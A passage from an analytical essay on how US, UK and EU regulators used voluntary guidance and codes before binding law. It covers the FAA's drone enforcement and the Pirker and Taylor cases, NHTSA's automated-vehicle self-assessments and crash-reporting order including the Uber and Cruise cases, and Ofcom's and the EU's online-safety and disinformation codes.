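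Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose judges hear appeals against FAA penalties and are not part of the FAA. He asked the judge to dismiss the case before any hearing on the facts, arguing that no regulation covered model aircraft and that the FAA could not enforce its guidance. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FAA replied that section 91.13 covered every aircraft even if the circular and the notice were not binding.

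Judge Patrick Geraghty dismissed the case on 6 March 2014. Because the FAA had never required hobbyists to register their models or certify them as airworthy, he inferred that it had not considered models to be aircraft. He also reasoned that asking hobbyists to comply voluntarily made little sense if mandatory regulations already applied to them, and that if every flying device were an aircraft, the FAA could fine someone for throwing a paper plane.

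Geraghty then looked for a binding rule in the drone guidance and found none. The FAA had written its 2005 memorandum and a 2008 revision for its own staff. The 2007 notice was either a nonbinding policy statement or an attempt at a legislative rule. As a legislative rule it was invalid, because the FAA had not published it as a proposal or given the required 30 days' notice. The FAA denied enforcing the notice, but Geraghty was not persuaded, because the agency had alleged that Pirker flew for payment, which mattered only under the notice.

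In a footnote, Geraghty wrote that after decades of telling hobbyists that only voluntary guidance applied, the FAA would probably have to take public comments before changing its position. His reasoning relied on the D.C. Circuit doctrine that the Supreme Court rejected a year later in Perez, so this part of the decision would not have lasted. The rest of the decision had little immediate effect, because the FAA appealed to the full board and said its appeal suspended the ruling (TheBlaze, 2014).

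The full board reversed the decision on 17 November 2014. Its opinion in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) relied on the statute, which defines an aircraft as anything people design or use for flight. The board admitted that this definition was very broad but found it clear, and it did not require anyone to be aboard. The 1981 circular did not exempt models from the ban on reckless flying. The board reasoned that the FAA could choose not to charge hobbyists without giving up its power to do so.

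The board sent the case back to Geraghty for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly, but the hearing never took place. On 16 January 2015 Pirker agreed to pay $1,100 without admitting any violation, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2015). His lawyer said the case had taken so long that it was no longer of much use to the drone industry (Engadget's *First drone operator fined by the FAA settles for $1,100* (2015)).

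### What the appeal settled

The board decided only that a drone is an aircraft and that the ban on careless or reckless flying applies to it. It did not decide whether the FAA could forbid commercial flights through a policy notice, and it said that the 2007 notice did "not dispose of the issue" before it. It also did not rule on the FAA's distinction between hobby and business use, as a law firm noted on Mondaq. News organizations had argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, but the board had long held that it could not decide constitutional questions.

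The decision still strengthened the FAA's case for the commercial ban. If a drone is an aircraft, then the ordinary regulations on airworthiness and pilots' licences arguably apply to it, and the 2007 notice was only a reminder of that. This argument's weakness is that it also covers hobbyists, and the FAA had told them for decades that they could fly without meeting those requirements.

No court resolved the matter before the ban became obsolete. In 2015 the FAA proposed a fine of about $2 million against SkyPan, which had taken aerial photographs of New York and Chicago for corporate clients without authorization between 2012 and 2014. SkyPan settled for $200,000 in January 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones*). A company that wanted a ruling on the ban had to risk a large penalty, and even then the case could settle before a judge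 decided the question.

The Pirker case suggests that regulators should base a penalty on a binding rule and choose a case in which someone was in danger. The FAA could defend its charge because section 91.13 was already in force and Pirker had allegedly nearly hit a pedestrian. It would have had a much harder time fining him for a safe paid flight. The prohibition in the 2007 notice did little to help the FAA's case and gave Pirker his best argument. The agency took more than three years after the flight to collect $1,100.

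Companies should not assume they are free to act just because no rule mentions their technology. Congress defined aircraft in 1958, long before camera drones were sold, and officials later applied that definition to drones. They can use other old powers in the same way, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to AI models in 2026. But this depends heavily on the statute's wording, as the FDA found when it lost the case over laboratory-developed tests.

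### From exemptions to Part 107

By then, Congress had given the FAA a better way to manage the interim period. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 ordered the agency to write a regulation for small drones. Under section 333, the agency could identify drones safe enough to fly before the regulation was ready and decide whether they needed airworthiness certificates. Section 336 protected hobbyists by barring the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft that met five conditions, such as staying under 55 pounds and giving way to crewed aircraft.

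The FAA granted the first six commercial exemptions under section 333 to film and television companies in September 2014. It had granted more than 5,000 by the time the regulation took effect in August 2016. Each company had to apply separately, and its operators needed a pilot's licence meant for crewed aircraft. The exemptions were slow to obtain, but they had a clear legal basis, which the 2007 notice lacked.

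Part 107, the regulation for small drones, replaced most of this with general conditions. A business can fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds without individual approval if the operator passes a test for a remote pilot certificate and keeps the drone in sight. The original version also limited flights to daylight and twilight and restricted where drones could fly. Part 107 came more than nine years after the FAA told businesses that they needed its approval.

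### Taylor v. Huerta and the hobbyists

In December 2015 the FAA issued a regulation requiring owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register, pay $5 and mark their aircraft with a number. Owners who did not comply risked fines and up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist near Washington, D.C., sued, relying on section 336.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the regulation as it applied to model aircraft in May 2017. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017), then a judge on that court, quoted the ban on any new rule "regarding a model aircraft" and wrote that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". The FAA had argued, much as it had successfully done against Pirker, that the law had always required aircraft owners to register and that the agency was simply ending its enforcement discretion. The judges disagreed because the FAA had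 created a new registration system, with new penalties, for people who had never had to register before. Section 336 did let the FAA act against hobbyists who endangered others, so a case like Pirker's would still have been possible.

Taylor had less success against the FAA's guidance. The 2015 version of the advisory circular told hobbyists that they "must not operate" in restricted airspace around Washington without authorization. Taylor argued that this too was a forbidden rule, but he filed about two months after the 60-day deadline for challenging FAA guidance directly. He said he had not known about the new circular until the FAA publicized it, but the court held that publication in the Federal Register was sufficient notice. It did not consider whether the FAA could put such a prohibition in a circular.

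Congress restored the registration requirement in a defence bill that President Trump signed on 12 December 2017 (Roberson, 2017), less than seven months after the ruling. In 2018 it repealed section 336 and set binding conditions for recreational flying. Congress had now imposed legal duties on hobbyists who had followed voluntary advice since 1981.

Taylor also challenged Part 107, which applied to hobbyists who did not meet the section 336 conditions. He argued that the FAA had always accepted that it lacked power over recreational models, and the FAA replied that it had only been exercising enforcement discretion. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Garland (2018) rejected the challenge without settling that dispute, because the 2012 statute gave the agency the power it needed. The FAA's regulations therefore had a clearer legal basis than its earlier guidance, whether or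 not the older statute alone would have been enough.

### Flight beyond the operator's sight

Ten years after Part 107, most commercial operators still need an individual waiver from the FAA to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. This makes it hard to use drones for work such as inspecting long power lines or searching a large disaster area.

The FAA has proposed a further regulation, Part 108, to make such flights routine. A 2024 statute required it to publish the proposal within four months and a final version within 16 months after that. The FAA published the proposal almost a year late, on 7 August 2025, which moved the final deadline to 7 December 2026. It missed President Trump's earlier deadline of 1 February 2026, set by executive order, according to DroneXL (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July and was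 still there on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

DroneXL attributes the delay mainly to a dispute over which aircraft must give way. The 1981 circular asked model aircraft to yield to full-sized ones, and section 336 made that a condition of its protection. The proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone, though not when the crewed aircraft is arriving at or leaving an airport. The FAA reopened public comment on this change in January 2026, which supports DroneXL's explanation. The change would give private pilots, many of whom have never flown a drone, a new duty that the FAA could hardly have imposed through a policy notice.

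## Voluntary safety reports for automated vehicles and compulsory crash reports

The FAA ran into trouble by treating a drone notice as law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of American cars and trucks, was more careful with self-driving vehicles. From 2016 it asked developers to describe their safety precautions, and it never tried to punish those that did not. In 2021 it ordered developers to report crashes, using a power Congress had given it long before. Crash reporting is still compulsory, but the agency has not set a standard for how well driving software must drive.

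### From fifteen points to twelve

NHTSA uses an automation scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Federal safety standards covered equipment such as brakes and air bags, and manufacturers certified their own compliance. A company could therefore sell a self-driving car of conventional design without federal approval.

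The U.S. Department of Transportation issued its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) as guidance so that it could publish it quickly. The policy asked each developer to send NHTSA a safety assessment letter covering 15 areas, such as cybersecurity, privacy and how the vehicle detects objects. For each area, a named company official would sign a statement that the company met the guidance, did not meet it, or considered it inapplicable. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new feature on public roads, and another after any significant update. It said it might make the letters compulsory. The request could not take effect until NHTSA completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers even voluntary federal requests for information. A new administration replaced the policy within a year.

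NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, published in September 2017, cut the list to 12 elements. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the removal of privacy, vehicle registration and ethics. It argued that NHTSA had no real expertise in privacy, that registration was a matter for the states, and that nobody agreed on the ethics.

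NHTSA also asked for much less in the new version. A developer could choose whether and when to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment", and did not have to delay testing. NHTSA would not review or approve the document. For each element, the developer would indicate either that it had considered it or that it did not apply, so the form no longer had an option for admitting that the company fell short. Like a frontier safety framework, the self-assessment was a company's own account of its precautions. NHTSA strongly encouraged states not to turn the guidance into law.

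### What companies published

Waymo, Ford and GM were the first three companies to publish self-assessments, according to Traffic Technology Today, and all three were testing cars within mapped areas of cities. By late 2019 NHTSA had only 16 self-assessments, while 62 developers had permits to test in California alone.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a request to renew the paperwork, has the fullest count of companies that published self-assessments. To estimate the size of the industry, staff combined the agency's index, California's permit holders and the companies that had filed crash reports, then removed those that had stopped operating in the United States. That left 59 companies, of which 27 had published a self-assessment in seven years. Two of the 27 had only a web page without a structured report, and the links to four more no longer worked. NHTSA knew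 of no company among the 27 that had fully updated its document.

This was a better response than the EPA got from nanomaterial companies, but nearly all of these developers were testing on public roads and had an obvious interest in public trust. NHTSA estimated that a self-assessment took 600 hours and cost about $70,600, a small amount for a large carmaker. A copy of NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index from August 2026 lists 26 companies, plus nine more whose links the agency had removed, and Tesla is not among them.

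The reports also varied in quality. Ensar Becic, who investigated self-driving crashes for the National Transportation Safety Board, described some as detailed and technical and others as "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* found that the reports had generally become more complete over time and rated BMW's among the most thorough.

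In its comments on the 2025 renewal, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, pointed out that NHTSA did not ask companies how they would share the data that outsiders need to check their safety claims. The institute wanted companies to say where they would publish their crashes and miles driven. NHTSA replied that changing the 2017 guidance was outside the scope of a paperwork renewal.

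### Stalled bills and state rules

Congress came close to making the guidance binding. On 6 September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have required developers to submit safety assessments and NHTSA to write a regulation on their contents, but the agency could not have made companies wait for its review before testing or selling vehicles. The bill would also have raised the cap on exemptions from existing safety standards from 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer to as many as 100,000, and pre-empted state rules on the design and performance of self-driving vehicles.

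A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, that October, but the full Senate never voted on it. Several Democratic senators thought its safety provisions too weak. Trial lawyers objected that companies could still force injured passengers into private arbitration. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2019.

Meanwhile, states adopted different policies. NHTSA usually regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but a car that drives itself does not fit neatly into either category. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that by June 2019, 29 states had some policy on testing and 21 had none. California required a permit for each stage, from testing with a driver aboard to public service, and required companies to report crashes and each time the system disengaged. Critics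 said that counting disengagements might tempt developers to leave the system in control for too long. Arizona had no special requirements for companies that kept an operator in the car.

Unlike NHTSA, Pennsylvania offered an optional permit to developers that submitted a safety plan. It accepted the federal self-assessment as part of the application. All six developers testing there applied, and state officials asked each for more information before approving any application. The officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval, which NHTSA's index explicitly did not provide.

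### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour under the control of Uber's software. The NTSB reconstructed the crash.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By then it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. It relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash.

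The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but traced it to Uber's decisions. The company had switched off Volvo's pedestrian braking during tests and reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had no corporate safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

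The board recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from everyone testing these systems on public roads, and that it evaluate whether each plan contained adequate safeguards, including ways to keep operators attentive. The 2017 guidance had only encouraged companies to "consider" whether monitoring the driver was reasonable. A competent reviewer who asked Uber how it ensured its operators watched the road would probably have found the problem. If the self-assessment had been compulsory but nobody had reviewed it, Uber might only have described its cameras.

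The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations. NHTSA (2020) declined them in a letter, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information for safety and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest" way to reach the shared goals. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus. Nearly five years later, Jennifer Homendy, by then chair of the NTSB, repeated the recommendations in comments on the 2025 renewal. NHTSA answered that its guidance "upholds a voluntary approach".

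### The Standing General Order

NHTSA did make crash reporting compulsory in June 2021, when it issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to named manufacturers and operators. The order rested on a provision of the federal vehicle safety statute that lets the agency require anyone to file reports or answer questions. NHTSA already had the duty to find safety defects and the power to make companies recall vehicles, and the order gave it information for that work. Ballard Spahr (2023) notes that the agency previously had few sources of timely crash notifications, and that these varied from company to company.

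NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems and the Level 2 systems in ordinary cars. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The duty starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The deadline depends on the type of system and the harm.

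| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or an air bag deploys | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

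Crashes with less expensive damage must also be reported in some cases, for example when the self-driving vehicle was the only one involved. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to keep the written narrative of a crash confidential.

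By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving automated driving systems. But the order does not require companies to report how far the vehicles drove, so *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could not derive a crash rate per mile from NHTSA's data alone.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2023 version mostly wrote down reporting practices that the agency already followed. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2025 amendment kept the order's basic structure, despite speculation that the Trump administration would repeal it, and eased several duties. One of these was the requirement to report the most serious crashes within one day. The current version was issued in April 2025 and lasts three years, so the duty to report will end in 2028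 unless NHTSA renews it.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required, but left out the dragging, although some employees had already seen it on video. A follow-up report ten days later left it out too. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

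The federal penalties came about a year later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept extra reporting requirements. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

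California's suspension did far more damage to Cruise than the fines did. NHTSA does not issue permits for driving, so it had nothing comparable to withdraw. The reporting order still mattered because it made an omission that might have been a public relations problem into a legal violation, with a clear deadline and a written record. Without the order, the government would have found it harder to prove that Cruise had done anything wrong in its dealings with NHTSA.

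The federal fines punished Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, not for how the car drove. NHTSA had no rule on what a driverless car should do after hitting someone. Its 2017 guidance covered behaviour after a crash as one of 12 elements and suggested that a vehicle might move to a safe place off the road, which is roughly what the Cruise taxi tried to do. A standard backed by a test might have forced someone to ask whether the car could detect a person underneath it.

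### The federal framework and a first driving standard

The Department of Transportation announced a new framework for automated vehicles in April 2025. Its first two actions amended the reporting order and extended an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

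By the following summer NHTSA was also planning requirements for how automated vehicles drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency would first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and tests to measure them. He hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The 2016 policy had already used the phrase "behavioral competencies." Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), which carries the interview, reports as background to the plan that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

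For now, companies must report crashes, recall vehicles with safety defects and meet the older equipment standards unless they obtain an exemption. No federal standard requires the software to recognize a pedestrian or stop for a school bus before a company puts it on the road. When driverless cars got in the way of police and fire crews, the department urged developers to find fixes, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA could order a recall if it found a defect, but it had no rule on such interference to enforce.

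Congress has also returned to the issue with a House bill of early 2026, again called the SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would limit what states can regulate and require developers to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Even if such a bill passes, the regulations could take years to write. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA's staff fell from 790 at the 2024 peak to 554 in January 2026.

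State and local governments are already acting on automated vehicles. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public resistance and lawsuits as driverless trucks move from testing to regular use. San Francisco has taken its complaints about Waymo to Washington after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

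### Who had to prove what

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that an early standard would have frozen a technology that nobody yet knew how to measure. For example, NHTSA is now trying to stop requiring manual brake pedals in vehicles that no human will ever drive, because regulators wrote the old equipment standards assuming that every car had a driver. A driving standard written in 2017 might have become just as outdated. Delay can also lead to more deaths if self-driving cars turn out to be safer than people, who kill tens of thousands on American roads each year. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from crashes for slowing the adoption of self-driving cars.

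Critics reply that companies kept the safety evidence even though the public carried the risk. Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote after the Tempe investigation that the guidance depended on a company's willingness to adopt it or a state's desire to do better. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, accused NHTSA of "chronic inaction". On this view, a developer should have to show that its vehicle is safe enough to test, whereas under the guidance other road users learned that a vehicle was unsafe only after a crash and an investigation.

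Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different rules. The case against an early performance standard is strong, because nobody had a reliable way to grade driving software in 2017, but the case against compulsory disclosure is much weaker. NHTSA's main reason for refusing the NTSB was that developers could not agree on how to evaluate the reports. That explains why NHTSA did not score the reports, but not why it could not require companies to file them. Pennsylvania's officials questioned six developers about their safety plans without an agreed metric, and all six continued testing there. Compulsory crash reporting did not stop the industry either, since Waymo expanded under it to run the country's largest robotaxi service.

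## British and European online codes written ahead of a statute

The British government had already decided to legislate when it published codes on terrorist content and child sexual abuse online in December 2020. It wanted platforms to start work before the law was ready. NHTSA, by contrast, published its guidance on self-driving cars without knowing whether Congress would ever pass a law on them. The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as an industry agreement. The EU kept that code and gave it legal weight through a statute four years later, whereas the British regulator eventually wrote new codes.

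### Britain's interim codes

The government had promised the two codes in a 2019 white paper, which set out its plans for legislation. Companies were to use them until a regulator could issue full ones.

In the five principles of its *Interim code of practice on terrorist content and activity online* (2020), the UK government asked platforms to keep terrorist content off their services and out of search results, cooperate with one another, let users report content and appeal against removals, and help the police. It suggested, for example, that platforms cut off livestreams of attacks while they were still running. A platform could remove a post if it suspected on the balance of probabilities that the post was terrorist content, without needing proof to the criminal standard.

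The UK government's *Interim code of practice on online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2020) had twelve principles and more technical detail. It encouraged platforms to check uploads against lists of hashes, digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have already identified. The code also encouraged them to look for new images, grooming and livestreamed abuse, and to consider whether their users were children.

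Both codes were "voluntary and non-binding". The government hoped that companies would use them to prepare for the law, and that their experience would help the regulator write better codes. But it asked companies to publish reports only "where appropriate", so it could not be sure it would learn much from them.

Neither interim code became binding. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023 and gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, the job of writing statutory codes. The UK government's *Voluntary Guidance For Internet Infrastructure Providers On Preventing Terrorism Online* stated that Ofcom's terrorism code would "supersede" the 2020 interim code. Ofcom's codes took effect in March 2025, so the interim period lasted four years and three months.

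Some of the interim code's substance survived in the measures that Ofcom proposed in 2023. These included hash matching and automated detection of web addresses known to host abuse images, and the interim code had recommended reference lists for both. A company that had adopted these tools in 2020 would have had less to do in 2025, although it would have received no legal credit for starting early.

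### How Ofcom's codes work as a safe harbour

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires search engines and services that host users' posts to meet broad duties, such as taking proportionate measures against illegal content. Ofcom's codes recommend specific measures for meeting them. If a company takes all the measures relevant to its service that a code recommends for a duty, Ofcom and the courts must treat it as complying with that duty.

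A company can also depart from the code, which is not an offence in itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Online safety* (2025), a company that uses alternative measures has to keep a record of them. Ofcom then decides whether they satisfy the duty, and must consider whether they cover the whole service and protect free expression and privacy. Ofcom and any court that hears the case must also take the code into account where relevant. A platform that builds its own system for detecting abuse images therefore risks failing to convince Ofcom that the system is good enough, a risk it could have avoided by following the code.

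Under the Act, a duty to deal with illegal content or to protect children also applies only once the first code on it comes into force. Companies therefore know what the regulator expects before they must comply, but a slow regulator can hold up the law. To limit the delay, Parliament gave Ofcom 18 months to submit its first drafts, with one possible extension of up to a year.

Ofcom submitted its codes on illegal content on 16 December 2024 (Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, 2025). Either House of Parliament then had 40 days to reject them, and neither did. Ofcom issued the codes on 24 February 2025, and they came into force on 17 March together with the related duties. Ofcom put its recommendations on terrorism, child abuse and other illegal content into two documents, one for search engines and one for services that host users' posts (DSIT's *Online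 Safety Act Illegal Content Codes of Practice 2024 explanatory memorandum*). The codes on protecting children followed on 25 July 2025.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act in October 2025, when it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. The case did not test the safe harbour, because a company has to answer Ofcom whichever safety measures it uses.

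### The EU's disinformation code

In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and several advertising bodies agreed the first EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, under pressure from the European Commission. In September 2020 the Commission said the code had given officials a structured way to monitor platforms. But it found that companies applied the code inconsistently across countries, and that the code lacked common definitions and had gaps in its coverage. The Commission also thought that self-regulation had built-in limits.

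The Commission published guidance in May 2021 on what a better code should contain. Negotiations among the companies, fact-checkers and campaign groups took just over a year. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories presented the revised code, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. These included keeping advertising money away from disinformation, labelling political adverts, acting against fake accounts and giving researchers data. Signatories chose which commitments to accept. They agreed to report on their progress and to join a permanent task-force chaired by the Commission.

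As Griffin (2024) points out in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, the Commission did not formally endorse the code, but everyone involved, including the industry that wrote it, understood that the Commission would not accept one that fell short of its guidance.

In October 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public health, and take measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The Act encourages industry codes but describes them as voluntary.

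Twitter, later renamed X, left the disinformation code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. It had been the only major platform to file an incomplete report that year (Krukowska 2023, *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*). Its representatives had said it now preferred Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Twitter is considering withdrawing from EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*).

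When Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, tweeted that "you can run but you can't hide", DW reported, since the company's duties under the Digital Services Act would start on 25 August. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, acknowledged that the code was voluntary but said that leaving it had attracted attention and that officials would scrutinise the company "vigorously and urgently". In *Twitter’s retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, published soon afterwards, the legal scholars Vander Maelen and Griffin asked whether a company is really free to leave a code if doing so can get it into legal trouble.

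### What conversion changed

The remaining signatories asked the Commission to recognise the code under the DSA. The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed on 13 February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July. The signatories then included Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but not X.

Since July 2025, each very large platform's annual audit has also covered its commitments under the disinformation code. A platform with a negative audit must tell the Commission how it will respond, and the audit could become evidence that the platform has broken its duty to reduce risks. The code is also now a benchmark for that duty. The Commission said in *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) that it may treat full adherence as an appropriate way to reduce the risks of disinformation.

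A platform that follows Ofcom's code has satisfied the corresponding duty. The EU code offers less protection because, under the DSA, joining and following a code does not by itself create a presumption of compliance. It gives the platform only a good argument that it has complied.

Much about the code stayed voluntary. Under the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), as it is now called, platforms still decide whether to join and which commitments to accept. A signatory can drop a commitment that is no longer relevant or practicable if it explains why, and can leave the code by notifying the task-force. Smaller signatories are not audited. Very large platforms are, but they give the auditor their own benchmarks for measuring compliance, which can differ between companies.

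Platforms could also revise their commitments just before the conversion, knowing that auditors would soon check them. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that many had cut theirs since 2022. Jahangir (2025), in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, reports that many large platforms declined the chapter on fact-checking. The code therefore gained legal weight at about the time its largest signatories were promising less. Any regulator that announces in advance that it will enforce voluntary commitments can expect something similar, unless companies have a reason to keep the promises they find hardest.

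EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research and campaign group that has long doubted the code's value, argued a year after the conversion that the code still had no proper means of enforcement. It noted that the board of regulators had not mentioned the code at its latest meeting, though one meeting proves little. Its more serious objection was that nobody had defined success, since counting labels and deleted posts measures how active a platform is, not whether disinformation reaches fewer people. This matters because an auditor can only check whether a platform did what it promised. A platform that promised to publish a number can pass its audit while the problem gets worse.

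The EU has since used a similar mixture of voluntary signature and legal weight in its code for general-purpose AI models.

### Leaving before and after conversion

Suppose two video platforms, each with 60 million monthly users in the EU, signed a code in 2022 promising to keep adverts away from disinformation. One leaves the code in May 2023, as Twitter did, and the other in January 2026.

A very large platform that leaves the EU's disinformation code in early 2023 notifies the code's task-force and stops reporting. It breaks no law, because the code has no legal force and the duties for very large platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) have not yet started. From late August 2023 it has to assess and reduce the risks of disinformation, but it can choose how. Auditors check its measures only against the DSA, since it has no commitments under the code. Once the code becomes a benchmark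 in July 2025, the Commission can compare the platform's measures with those in the code, even though the platform is no longer a signatory. The platform then has to show that its own measures work about as well.

The platform that leaves in 2026 also only has to notify the task-force, and the Commission cannot fine it for leaving. But its promise about adverts was open to audit from July 2025, so a failure in the second half of that year could still appear in an audit report. After it leaves, it has to show that it is reducing the risk in some other way. If it lets adverts run next to disinformation again, the Commission could open a case but would have to prove a breach of the DSA itself. The platform's earlier reports could make that easier by showing that it was once able to do better.

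By 2026 the two platforms have almost the same legal duties, and the main difference is how much the Commission knows about them. If either platform refuses a formal invitation from the Commission to rejoin and doesn't properly explain why, the Commission may take that into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the DSA.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of adverts and its refusal to give researchers data. The disinformation code also covers adverts and research data, but the Commission relied on the articles of the DSA, which applied to X whether or not it had signed any code.

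Leaving the code made X harder for outsiders to monitor. Signatories publish regular reports on their commitments in a common format. X still has to file a risk assessment with the Commission, but it published only a redacted version, and the Commission refused to release the full text. The European Ombudsman ruled in May 2026 that this refusal was maladministration (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*).

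### Could governments use codes to suppress legal speech?

Governments in Europe can order platforms to remove illegal posts, but usually not lawful ones. Critics fear that informal codes offer a way around this limit. Officials can encourage platforms to adopt a code, hint at penalties for those that refuse, and leave them to delete lawful posts under their own terms of service. Vander Maelen and Griffin warn that the threat of proceedings under the DSA could push platforms into "voluntarily" suppressing legal but politically controversial content. The person who wrote the post would then have no government decision to challenge, and the platform would have little reason to risk a fine to defend the post. In the United States, NRA v. Vullo limits this kind of pressure on third parties.

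The British interim code on terrorism covered only illegal content, although platforms that acted on suspicion were bound to remove some lawful posts by mistake. The child abuse code also called for platforms to act on material that "may not be illegal on its face" but that other information might connect to abuse. Few people would defend a right to post such material. The removal of lawful posts is a greater worry with disinformation, because false claims about politics or health are often lawful.

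Defenders of the EU code reply that most of it concerns advertising money, fake accounts, labels and access to data rather than deleting posts. Its definition of disinformation excludes satire, parody and clearly identified partisan commentary, and signatories must apply the code in line with EU law on fundamental rights. Griffin, who shares some of the critics' concerns, adds that direct state control over the rules for online speech would create its own problems, and that many scholars would rather have companies and civil society groups write the details. The DSA also lets users contest a platform's decision to remove their posts.

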